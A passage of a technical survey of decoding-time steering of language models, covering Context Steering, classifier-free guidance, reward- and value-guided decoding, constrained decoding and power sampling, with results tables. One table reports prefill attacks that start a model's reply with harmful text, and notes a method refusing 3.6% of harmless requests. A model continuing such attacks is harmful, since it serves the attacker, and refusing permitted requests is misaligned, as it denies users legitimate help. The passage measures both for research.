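The table shows how this affects a hypothetical token whose probability is 0.02 without the context and 0.20 with it. Beside this, it lists the answers that He and colleagues got from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

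| $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ | Invented token's probability | Answer to the toddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 0.0001 | A formal definition relating force to acceleration |
| −1 | 0 | 0.02 | A friendly offer to explain, then $F = ma$ and two cars |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | "Oh, wow!", a secret code and a toy car |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | "WOWZA!", with giggling |
| 3 | 4 | 0.998 | "WOWZA!" again, and "you little TODDLER you!" |

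The paper also gives a formula for the probability of a whole answer $y$ to the question $x$:

$$P(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}, \text{ rescaled.}$$

This doesn't match the rule for the logits. At $\lambda = 0$ it gives the model without the context, while the logit rule gives ordinary prompting, so the exponent should be $1+\lambda$. (An appendix on combining several contexts adds $\lambda$ times the difference to the no-context logits, and there the exponent is right.)

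The formula also rescales once, over whole answers, whereas the program rescales at every token. In the example, the weights at $\lambda = 1$ add up to 2.65 before rescaling, but they add up to 1 at a point where the context makes no difference. Because these totals vary with the text so far, dividing by them changes the odds between whole answers. This difference disappears at $\lambda = 0$, because every total is 1 and multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the ordinary probability of the answer.

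### What the log-ratio measures

Bayes' rule relates the two runs of the model to the probability of the context:

$$\frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(C \mid y, x)}{P(C \mid x)}.$$

The left side is the ratio that Context Steering amplifies, and the right side is the factor by which reading the answer should raise our estimated probability that the user is a toddler.

Suppose one person in fifty who asks about Newton's law is a toddler, and that an answer opening with "WOWZA!" has probability 0.001 in general and 0.02 for toddlers. The ratio is 20, so seeing this opening raises the probability that the asker is a toddler from 2% to 40%. A plain explanation with a ball, equally likely for toddlers and grandparents, has a ratio of 1 and gets no boost, however well it teaches. The log-ratio measures how strongly a text suggests the context, so a phrase like "you little TODDLER you!"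 can score very high without serving the user.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the same identity to apply an image-generation technique to text. Image models had used a separate classifier to judge whether a picture fitted its label, and Bayes' rule lets the generator's own probabilities replace that classifier. The rule for text adds $\gamma$ times the log-ratio to the log-probabilities of the model without the prompt. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", it made tokens about dragons and Paris more likely and "Queensland" and "1913" less likely.

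This reading assumes that the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that the probability of an answer without the context equals its average over all the contexts a user might have given, weighted by how common they are. The program gets this number by deleting the context from the prompt and running the model again, so the two may differ. If they do, the log-ratio only approximates the evidence for the context. Some researchers extend the idea to steering vectors, which they see as shifting the model's beliefs about its context.

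Several results of He and colleagues fit the Bayesian reading. Amplifying "I am a black person interested in science" to $\lambda = 3$ produced an explanation of Newton's law in which a police officer runs to stop the user in the street. No helpfulness score would favour that answer, but it reflects an association the model had learned. Negative strengths also don't reliably produce opposites. At $\lambda = -3$, a context about being weak in science and mathematics didn't produce an answer written for an expert, because text unlikely to come from a struggling student could come from almost anyone else.

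### Tests of Context Steering

To test whether people notice the effect, He and colleagues paired films with genres they don't belong to, as in a request about *Blade Runner 2049* from a fan of comedies. The test used 70 answers, covering 14 pairs at five values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 3. Fifteen participants each rated all the answers from 1 (not personalised) to 5, without knowing the values of $\lambda$. Ratings rose with $\lambda$ (rank correlation 0.67).

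Participants were told to ignore whether the answers were factually correct. The study therefore shows that a higher $\lambda$ makes the context easier to recognise, as we would expect from Bayes' rule, but not whether the answers are better. For example, the answer for the comedy fan at $\lambda = 3$ described comic relief in Jared Leto's delivery, which might not be useful for choosing a film.

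A separate test measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the OpenBookQA dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at $\lambda = 3$, and irrelevant or false contexts, such as "Math is not real", did not lower it more than other contexts did. This is mildly reassuring, although multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model invents details in free text.

A context can also help on one kind of question and hurt on another. In a test of social bias, the researchers added a sentence saying that all people deserve equal treatment. Accuracy rose with $\lambda$ on ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", but the added sentence reduced accuracy on questions that contained enough information to answer.

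Running the model twice per token roughly doubles the computation. This still takes less computation than repeatedly asking the model to make its answer more personal, since each request adds to the text it has to process.

### Inferring the context from a text

If the method gives a probability for a text at each strength, we can also start from the text and ask which strength makes it most likely. He and colleagues treat all strengths as equally plausible beforehand, so that

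$$P(\lambda \mid y, C, x) = \frac{P_\lambda(y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{\lambda'} P_{\lambda'}(y \mid C, x)}.$$

In practice they try a set of candidate values for $\lambda$. They also recommend contrasting two opposed contexts, because "I am of low STEM proficiency" on its own makes every text about science more likely, whatever its level. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the same method gives the probability of each candidate context. Fitting $\lambda$ to a given text is a first step towards learning a reward from a few examples.

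The test used hateful tweets that make their point indirectly, through irony or puns. People had labelled each tweet with the statement it implied, for example that immigrants are invaders. The method had to pick that statement from two or three candidates by finding which one made the tweet most likely.

| Group the tweets target | Candidates | Context Steering | Prompted model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
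| Black people | 2 | 82% | 50% | 88% |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47% | 37% | 64% |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5% | 62% | 63% |

The first two groups had about 70 tweets each and the third had 50, so only the first difference between the method and the prompted model is clearly larger than chance variation. People also did badly on two of the groups, so some labels are probably debatable. In another test, three people rated how strongly tweets promoted a stereotype, and the inferred $\lambda$ agreed with their ratings better than GPT-3.5's scores did.

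These results are modest evidence that a model's probabilities contain usable information about the context. But the inference can go wrong when the text resembles neither of the two contexts being compared. For example, answers written for a toddler scored as less suited to beginners than answers written for other novices, apparently because their playful style was so different from both comparison texts.

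### Whether there is a correct strength

Conditioning has a natural strength, $\gamma = 1$. If a user says "I am a toddler" once, $\gamma = 2$ counts that evidence twice. A reward has no natural strength, since doubling both the reward and $\beta$ changes nothing, so developers choose the balance between the reward and the KL penalty by trial. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to train language models on human feedback set a target KL divergence and raised $\beta$ whenever the model exceeded it. A more recent run on a seven-billion-parameter model used $\beta = 0$ and still looked healthy after about a million training episodes.

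However, other strengths are often more useful than the natural one. When Sanchez and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 1.5 in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. The same change reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions and yes-or-no reading questions in all four sizes of LLaMA they tested.

For programming problems, mild strengths mostly improved the chance of success on the first attempt. But the smallest model's chance of success within 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 18.3% at $\gamma = 1.5$, because its attempts had become less varied. Very high strengths can make the text incoherent.

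Sanchez and colleagues gave a chatbot instructions such as "write a sad response" and contrasted each one with the chatbot's default instruction. They collected 611 votes from 71 people. At $\gamma = 3$, voters judged that the amplified answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, with no loss of relevance to the user's question.

Gains of this kind are consistent with the conditioning view, because $\gamma = 1$ is correct only if the model has learned the right conditional probabilities. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MCLR*, found that image models often haven't learned them. Pictures generated from the same random noise under different labels looked too much alike, which suggests that the models underuse the label. A higher strength can compensate for this. *MCLR* also proves that the guided model is the optimum of a training objective that contrasts one class with others,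 much as DPO contrasts answers, so guidance can be read in terms of reward here too. It is uncertain whether text models underuse their prompts in the same way.

The best strength can also be below one. When He and colleagues gave a model 24 of a user's old tweets as context and asked for a paraphrase in that user's style, overlap with the real tweet was highest at $\gamma = 0.5$. They suggest this is because much of the context was irrelevant. They also used $\gamma = 0.5$ to classify the hateful tweets. Once the strength is tuned this way, conditioning loses much of its advantage over a reward.

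The objection that every distribution has a reward also applies to this view, because we can invent evidence to fit any reweighting, as long as no answer's probability rises without limit relative to the reference model. For example, we can describe a chatbot that stops mid-sentence as conditioning on the approval of an inspector who likes fragments. Calling a method conditioning is informative only if we can identify the evidence without looking at the output. Context Steering passes this test at $\gamma = 1$, where the evidence is a sentence the user wrote. Reward training passes it if $e^{r/\beta}$ is a measured probability, such as the probability that readers find a text inoffensive, but not if developers choose $\beta$ because the results look good.

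Conditioning can favour good answers if the context contains information about quality. A forum post, *take 13 rlhf bad conditioning good*, recommends collecting people's ratings of texts, putting each rating in front of its text, and training a model to predict the combined sequence. The model can then be prompted with a high rating to produce text that people would rate highly. According to the post, this is better than reward training for language models, though not clearly so for agents acting in the world. The method avoids a separate reward model, but people still have to rate the texts.

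## The view that good control needs an explicit reward or value function

If people have to rate texts anyway, a developer can use the ratings to train a program that scores new text, then use its scores to guide decoding. The main argument for doing so is that a contrast between two prompts only measures how strongly a text suggests one of them, while a trained scorer is at least meant to measure what the developer cares about. The developer can also check the scorer against ratings not used in training.

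A theoretical argument also supports this view. If the target is the exponential tilt of the reference model, we can derive exactly what to add to each token's logit, and calculating it requires a reward.

### The optimal next-token rule

Suppose the program has produced an unfinished text $s$ and must choose the next token. Under the tilt, the correct probability of a token $v$ is the total probability of all answers that begin with $s\,v$, divided by the total for all answers that begin with $s$. Each answer has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The $Z$ cancels from the division, as does the reference probability of $s$, which leaves

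$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\,v\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\big]}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the reference model might complete the text. With the value function defined earlier, $V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid s]$, this becomes

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{V(s\,v)/\beta}.$$

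The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so rescaling cancels it. In the shoe example at $\beta = 1$, $e^V$ is 3.89 after "Sorry" and 1 after "No". Multiplying these by the reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 gives 1.55 and 0.60, which rescale to 72% and 28%. These match the tilted probabilities of the polite and curt replies.

Researchers call $V$ a soft value because it lies between the average reward of the completions and the best one. It approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the best when $\beta$ is close to zero.

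The soft value can differ greatly from a plain average of the reward. Suppose the reference model chooses openings A and B equally often. A always leads to a reward of 1, while B leads to a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected reward of 1, but at $\beta = 1$ the soft value of B is 2.67, and the optimal rule chooses B 84% of the time. The rule favors B because it also guides the later tokens, which raises the chance of getting the reward of 4 after B to 95%. A plain average assumes that guidance stops after the next token.

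Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, credit this formula to earlier work and state that it requires the chosen token to fully determine the next text. This is true when a model simply writes. If the outcome after B depended on something outside the model, such as a search engine's results, guidance could not steer towards the good outcome and the formula would overrate B.

### Why scores for finished answers can mislead

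Averaging over every possible completion of a real text is infeasible. An easy shortcut is to score the unfinished answer with an ordinary reward model, which was trained on finished ones. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) did this at every token. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with unguided greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged the guided answer better or equal in 64.33% of cases.

This shortcut is weak because the training loss compares only finished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores of unfinished answers can therefore take any values. For example, a reward model could give 0 to every unfinished text and still fit people's choices perfectly. The chatbot would then begin with "No" 60% of the time, as it did without guidance, and guidance would change only the last token of each answer.

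This theorem concerns what training permits, and a real reward model may still score partial text sensibly. But the TreeBoN experiments described earlier found only a weak correlation between an ordinary reward model's scores for partial text and its scores for the finished text, so the problem also occurs in practice.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues cut the preferred and rejected answers to the same length, for every length, and train the scorer to prefer the piece from the preferred answer. With unlimited data, the difference between two scores gives the probability that the first text is the start of the preferred answer. In their tests, this method beat ARGS and roughly matched PPO and DPO. However, it doesn't sample from the tilt. Each next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two different tilts, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter,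 and no single reward-trained model corresponds to the whole procedure.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores an unfinished answer by its best possible completion instead. It adds a training constraint that makes each text's score equal to the highest score among its one-token extensions. This score is the limit of the soft value as $\beta$ goes to zero.

### How the main designs work

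*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) chooses each new token from the language model's $k$ most likely candidates. It appends each candidate to the text, and a small reward model rates the $k$ results between 0 and 1. The method then adds a multiple of each rating to the candidate's logit and samples from the $k$ candidates. If the ratings are multiplied by 10, the probability of a candidate rated 0.9 relative to one rated 0.6 rises by a factor of about 20. Because the reward model reads from left to right, it can reuse its calculations for the earlier text and process only the new token.

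Deng and Raffel trained the scorer on comments that people had rated for toxicity. It learned to predict a comment's rating from each of its prefixes, using squared error and giving longer prefixes more weight. The average minimizes squared error, so the scorer learns roughly the average rating of comments that start with a given prefix. In effect it is an early value function, though it averages over comments that people wrote rather than the model's own completions.

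Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, score a partial answer by the average reward of the base model's completions. One way to train the scorer is to sample answers from the base model and fit the score of each partial answer to the finished answer's reward. Another, called CD-Q, trains the score of each partial answer to match the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the true reward only when the answer is complete. CD-Q can learn from answers that the base model didn't generate.

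The program can add the resulting scores to the log-probabilities, or it can work in blocks, drawing several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeping the highest-scoring one, and repeating. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-$N$ must finish all $N$ answers first.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their token rule is optimal, but their objective assumes the base model will finish the answer unguided, so the rule would rate openings A and B equally. Zhou and colleagues correct this by learning the soft value. In their method, the guided model writes the start of an answer, the unguided model finishes it, and the program records the reward. The starts are guided because the scorer has to be accurate on the kind of text that guidance produces. A network then learns the whole distribution of final rewards, from which the program can calculate $V$ for any $\beta$ without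 retraining. For a maths problem, where the reward is 1 or 0, the program needs only the probability $p$ of a correct finish, and the token's weight is $1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$. A value model with one billion parameters was enough to improve a language model with 70 billion.

In GenARM, Xu and colleagues get token scores without a separate value function. Their reward model is itself a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is its log-probability:

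$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

GenARM trains its reward model $\pi_r$ on ordinary preference pairs with the usual loss. During decoding, it multiplies each base-model probability by $\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$ and rescales, so the method looks much like others that combine several language models, such as DExperts.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward, like DPO's log-ratio, can match the optimum of any other reward. But the proof applies to whole answers, and the token rule can miss the target even when $\pi_r$ is perfect, meaning its probabilities are proportional to $e^r$. In the shoe example, such a model gives "No" 9% and "Sorry" 91%. When these are combined with the base model's 60% and 40%, the chatbot opens with "No" 13% of the time instead of the 28% the tilt requires.

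*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) works directly from preferences. Given an unfinished text, the program generates one greedy completion and several random ones, and a judge decides whether each random completion beats the greedy one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two completions' rewards. The greedy completion's reward is the same for all candidate tokens, so it cancels, and the optimal rule can be computed from win probabilities alone.

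A small guidance model learns the win rate of each candidate token. At $\beta = 1$, the rule multiplies the token's probability by its odds of winning, so a token whose completions win 80% of the time gets a weight of 4. The rule is approximate because it uses one average win rate, while the exact formula takes a soft average over completions.

| Method | Main base model | Data for the scorer | Added computation per token | Headline result |
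|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | GPT-2 Large | 2 million comments rated for toxicity | 240% on GPT-2 Large, 3% on a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters | Lowest average toxicity of any method tested, including retraining |
| Controlled Decoding | PaLM 2-XXS | Answers scored by a reward model that was fitted to preference pairs | One pass of a scorer as large as the base model | In blocks, the same reward as best-of-$N$ with $N$ up to ten times smaller |
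| GenARM | LLaMA, 7 billion | Preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness | One pass of a 7-billion reward model | 51% against DPO, counting ties as half |
| PITA | Llama 3, 8 billion | Judged comparisons with greedy completions, collected in rounds | A small guidance model running alongside | 77.1% on school maths problems, up from 69.1% |

The first two rows are dated, since the base models were small and Deng and Raffel's toxicity test used continuations of at most 20 tokens. GenARM's comparison with DPO covered 300 prompts, so 51% is effectively a tie. Under the same GPT-4 judge, ARGS scored 27% against DPO, and in a separate test with other models its longer answers often turned into gibberish. With GenARM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 70-billion-parameter language model also recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the larger model directly with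 DPO.

Learning the scores in advance saves a lot of time. GenARM, which does this, took 7 seconds to produce 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 131. Transfer-Q tries ten candidates at every token and generates 20 more tokens after each to see how it turns out. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses such lookahead within sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of partial answers and resamples the promising ones.

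### What a value function can fix

The clearest evidence that value functions help comes from an artificial puzzle called a star graph. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write out the path to a given goal. Models trained to predict the next token pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so they succeed a third of the time when there are three paths.

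Bobbili and colleagues report accuracies on graphs with three paths of length eight, using GPT-2 Medium. The original model reached 33%. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, lowered accuracy to 26%, and DPO reduced it to zero because the model stopped giving the correct paths any probability. Controlled Decoding reached 99.5%, Q♯ 98.6% and PITA 99.9%.

All these methods aim at nearly the same tilt, so the failures of DPO and REINFORCE come from training rather than from their target. Changing the weights of a model that has learned a bad shortcut seems harder here than learning separately which first steps succeed. The puzzle also suits value functions unusually well, because only one choice matters and a program can check the answer.

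On the maths problems in the table, the advantage is smaller. PITA scored 77.1%, close to the 78.4% of Q♯, which had access to the correct answers during training. But with a majority vote over eight attempts, PITA scored 86.2% and the unmodified model 85.8%. PITA also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model than Q♯, at 6.15 compared with 2.65.

### Comparisons from 2026

Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods on models with three billion parameters: ARGS, CD-Q, and the version of ARGS that Rashid and colleagues trained on partial answers. When scored by reward models, all three gave less helpful but more harmless answers than the reference model they guided. Best-of-$N$ did much better and was competitive with a DPO variant designed for safety. Conventional reinforcement learning with a safety constraint did best overall.

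CD-Q was the strongest of the token-level methods, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its estimate of future reward. They reimplemented it because no code was available. GPT-4o-mini rated CD-Q more favourably than the reward models did, but GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models, so it may have rated general quality both times. The results are stronger evidence against scoring token by token than against training a scorer, because best-of-$N$ also uses a trained scorer but applies it only to finished answers.

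Gradient-guided decoding uses a reward model in a different way. Sampling methods can only choose among texts that the base model happens to produce, whereas the gradient of the reward, meaning how the score would change as each token changes, can suggest a token the model would rarely choose. Earlier attempts adjusted all the logits this way and often produced incoherent text. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, intervene only where the model is uncertain:

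1. The program measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely.
2. Above a threshold, it uses the gradient to choose one "nudging" token and inserts it.
3. The model continues on its own until the next uncertain point.
4. The program repeats the nudge a few times, scores each resulting segment with the reward model, and keeps the best.

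(The minus sign in the printed formula for step 2 is presumably an error, since it would select the token ranked lowest by the gradient.) In the safety test, this procedure inserted a token at about one position in ten. It needs no new training because it uses an existing reward model.

The table gives results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The attack starts the model's reply with harmful text to test whether the model continues it. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

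| | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 44.1% | |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

Without the gradient, the same procedure let through 38% of attacks, so the gradient accounts for much of the safety gain. It added only about one percentage point on MMLU-Pro. With a three-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the gradient-guided method barely beat the best alternatives and did slightly worse on one reasoning test. It also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

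ARGS does better here than Chittepu and colleagues found. Both ARGS and the gradient method score unfinished text with a reward model meant for finished answers, a practice Rashid and colleagues criticised. A strong reward model may judge partial answers well enough in some settings, but this is hard to rely on, since ARGS reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3% with the smaller model.

### The reply from the training-free side

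People who prefer training-free control can argue first that it doesn't require a large rated dataset. Reward-Augmented Decoding needed two million rated comments to reduce toxicity, and it needed another scorer and millions of reviews to control sentiment. A shop that wants a warmer chatbot has no such dataset, but it can write two prompts in a minute and replace them the next day.

A trained scorer also introduces errors. When Bobbili and colleagues replaced the correct answers in Q♯ with a reward model they had fitted to preferences, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 78.4% to 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%. The reward model's quality depended heavily on how much data it had. Even a good scorer becomes less reliable when a program searches hard for high scores. Lin and Zhang saw best-of-$N$'s accuracy fall while its reward kept rising.

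A reward may not require training. *REAR* (2026) derives a score from the model's own probabilities with and without a written statement of the user's preferences, and uses it to rank complete answers or choose among partial ones. Over a whole answer, this score reduces to a simple log-ratio. For a single token, the difference between two value functions remains, so the log-ratio alone is not the right correction. This supports the theoretical case for value functions, but also suggests that a developer who can rank finished answers may not need to train a value function.

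Defenders of trained scorers answer that one scorer can serve many models. Mudgal and colleagues' scorer still helped when they applied it to a base model that was not used to train it. Both Controlled Decoding and GenARM can also combine scorers for several goals, with weights that the operator can change at will. However, a goal that none of the scorers represents still requires new data.

*SyRuP* (2026) combines the two approaches for chatbots that should follow an operator's instructions. For each plausible token, it adds a learned reward and a contrast between the model's logits under the operator's prompt and under a neutral prompt. Each term has its own weight, and setting either weight to zero leaves only the other method. The learned reward estimates how well a token follows the operator's prompt, whatever that prompt asks for, so a new instruction does not necessarily require a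 new scorer.

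## Whether reweighting one token at a time reaches the intended distribution over whole answers

In the Context Steering example, rescaling at every token changed the odds between whole answers. Other decoders that adjust one token at a time have the same problem, even if they add exactly the intended score to every token.

### The factor that tokenwise rescaling removes

Let $a(v \mid s)$ be the number that a method adds to the log-probability of token $v$ after the text $s$. In contrastive methods it is $\gamma$ times a log-ratio. Adding these numbers up along an answer $y$ gives $A(y)$. The sequence-level target, which rescales only once, is

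$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{A(y)}.$$

No program can compute $Z$ for real text, so the decoder rescales at each step instead:

$$\pi_{\text{tok}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, e^{a(y_t \mid y_{<t})}}{Z_t(y_{<t})}.$$

The normaliser $Z_t$ is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along the answer gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{A(y)}$ divided by the product of the normalisers, and therefore

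$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(y) = \pi_{\text{tok}}(y)\, \frac{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}{Z}.$$

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, state this relation for a method that combines models trained on different rewards by adding up their weighted log-ratios. It also gives the decoder's implicit reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tok}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta A(y) - \beta \sum_t \log Z_t(y_{<t}).$$

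The first term on the right is the intended reward. A tokenwise decoder is therefore exactly optimal for the intended reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the log-normalisers.

Our example language has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and its answers are two tokens long. The reference model always gives each token probability 0.5. A second model gives the same probabilities except after an initial $a$, where it gives $a$ probability 0.9 and $b$ probability 0.1. We contrast the two models at $\gamma = 2$.

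| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second model | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reference times squared ratio | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sequence-level target | 61.4% | 0.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Tokenwise decoder | 49.4% | 0.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The target starts with "a" 62% of the time because "aa" scores so well, but the decoder starts with "a" only 50% of the time. The two models agree at the first step, so there is no difference to amplify. At the second step, after "a", the weights are 1.62 and 0.02. The decoder divides them by their sum, 1.64, which removes the advantage "a" should have had over "b" as the first token.

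At $\gamma = 1$ the gap disappears, as it did for Context Steering, because every normaliser is 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it reverses, and the target starts with "a" 47% of the time. In general, when we contrast a model with the reference, every normaliser is at least 1 for $\gamma > 1$ and at most 1 for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Strong amplification should therefore favour openings after which the two models disagree, but a tokenwise decoder does not account for this.

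The same error affects decoding-time realignment. In the shoe example, doubling the log-ratios of whole answers gave exactly the tilt for half the $\beta$, but doubling them token by token makes the chatbot open with "No" 9% of the time instead of 7%. An exact value function would correct this.

### Forbidding tokens

Programs that call language models often need the output in a fixed format, such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Locally constrained decoding sets a token's probability to zero if no valid output could follow it, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Companies use this method widely in commercial products, according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026). As with the earlier ban on swear words, the intended distribution usually keeps the model's relative odds among valid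 outputs.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from earlier work in which the two distributions differ greatly. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The format allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/17.

The constrained decoder starts with 0 half the time. After that, every remaining digit must be 0, so it writes 00000 with probability 1/2. Each of the last four steps has a normaliser of 1/2, because the format rules out the digit 1, which has half of the model's probability. Multiplying the probability of 00000 by the product of these normalisers, 1/16, would make it as likely as each of the other valid strings. At $\beta = 1$, the decoder therefore behaves as if 00000 had a reward 2.77 higher than any other valid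 string, although all valid strings satisfy the format equally.

For a ban, the missing factor is the probability that the model, writing freely after this token, would finish with a valid output. Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate this probability from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per format, using information that the format checker already tracks. They then multiply each allowed token's probability by the estimate. Averaged over formats, they report getting four to five times closer to the intended distribution in KL divergence than plain masking does, with at most 25% more running time.

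### Raising a whole answer's probability to a power

Low temperature is the most familiar tokenwise rule. It raises every token's probability to a power $\alpha$ above one and rescales. Power sampling applies the power to whole answers instead:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha.$$

This is the change of temperature over whole answers mentioned earlier. Its implied reward is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the answers that were already most likely gain the most.

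Suppose a model opens with A 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten endings. The other 40% of the time it opens with B, which always has the same ending. At $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so it opens with A 69% of the time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of complete answers instead. Each of the ten answers after A has probability 0.06, so their squares add up to 0.036, compared with 0.16 for the single answer after B, and A's share falls to 18%. Power sampling therefore favours openings that lead to confident continuations, and the hope is that sound reasoning leads to them more often than unsound reasoning does.

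Karan and Du, who applied power sampling to reasoning in 2025, sampled from this target with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In outline:

1. The program writes an answer at low temperature.
2. It picks a random position, keeps the text before it, and rewrites the rest at low temperature.
3. It multiplies together the normalisers along the rewritten part, and does the same for the old version.
4. If the new product is larger, it keeps the new answer. Otherwise it keeps the new answer with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
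5. It repeats steps 2 to 4.

With enough repetitions this gives the exact power distribution. The comparison in step 4 needs only the normalisers because everything else cancels.

*Sampling for Quality* compares this method with training, using three models of seven billion parameters, and takes its baseline figures from earlier work. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition maths problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. GRPO here refers to models trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Power-SMC (Azizi et al., 2026) is a faster sampler for the same power target.

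| Percentage correct | Qwen2.5, MATH500 | Qwen2.5, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math, HumanEval | DeepSeek-Math, MATH500 | DeepSeek-Math, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 41.5 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 42.7 |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 70.6 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 47.0 |
| Power-SMC | 71.6 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 58.5 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
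| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.5 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Reinforcement learning did better than power sampling on maths, its training subject, for all three models. Power sampling did better on programming for the two Qwen models but not for DeepSeek. For the Qwen models, low temperature alone accounts for well over half of power sampling's improvement, so only the remainder can come from working with whole answers.

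On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Karan and Du's method may offer no gain over low-temperature sampling. DeepSeek-Math scored 34.5% with their method and 43.0% at low temperature.

These results may not reflect the true power target either. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier code rewrote an answer only up to its current length, so answers could get shorter but never longer. In their two-token example, this sampler misplaces half its probability, however long it runs. Their version always allows rewriting up to the full length.

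They also run several samplers in parallel at different powers. The low-power samplers try more varied lines of reasoning, and neighbouring samplers can swap answers. A proposed swap is always accepted if the lower-power sampler holds the answer that is more likely under the base model. They report beating models trained with reinforcement learning in nearly all settings, and that a nine-billion-parameter model matches the reported scores of some frontier models. Comparisons with reported scores are less controlled than direct tests, so I would give more weight to the first claim.

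Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, object to the target distribution itself. If the ten endings after opening A are ten ways of explaining the same correct result, power sampling applies the power to each one separately, and the result loses probability because it can be explained in many ways. They instead add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to a final answer, then apply the power to the total. In the example, this restores A's share to 69%.

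To approximate this target, their program first generates $K$ separate pieces of reasoning. It then writes one answer, at each step multiplying the $K$ next-token distributions, one from each piece of reasoning. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests, and LiveCodeBench consists of harder contest problems.

| Percentage correct | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
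|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Power sampling | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
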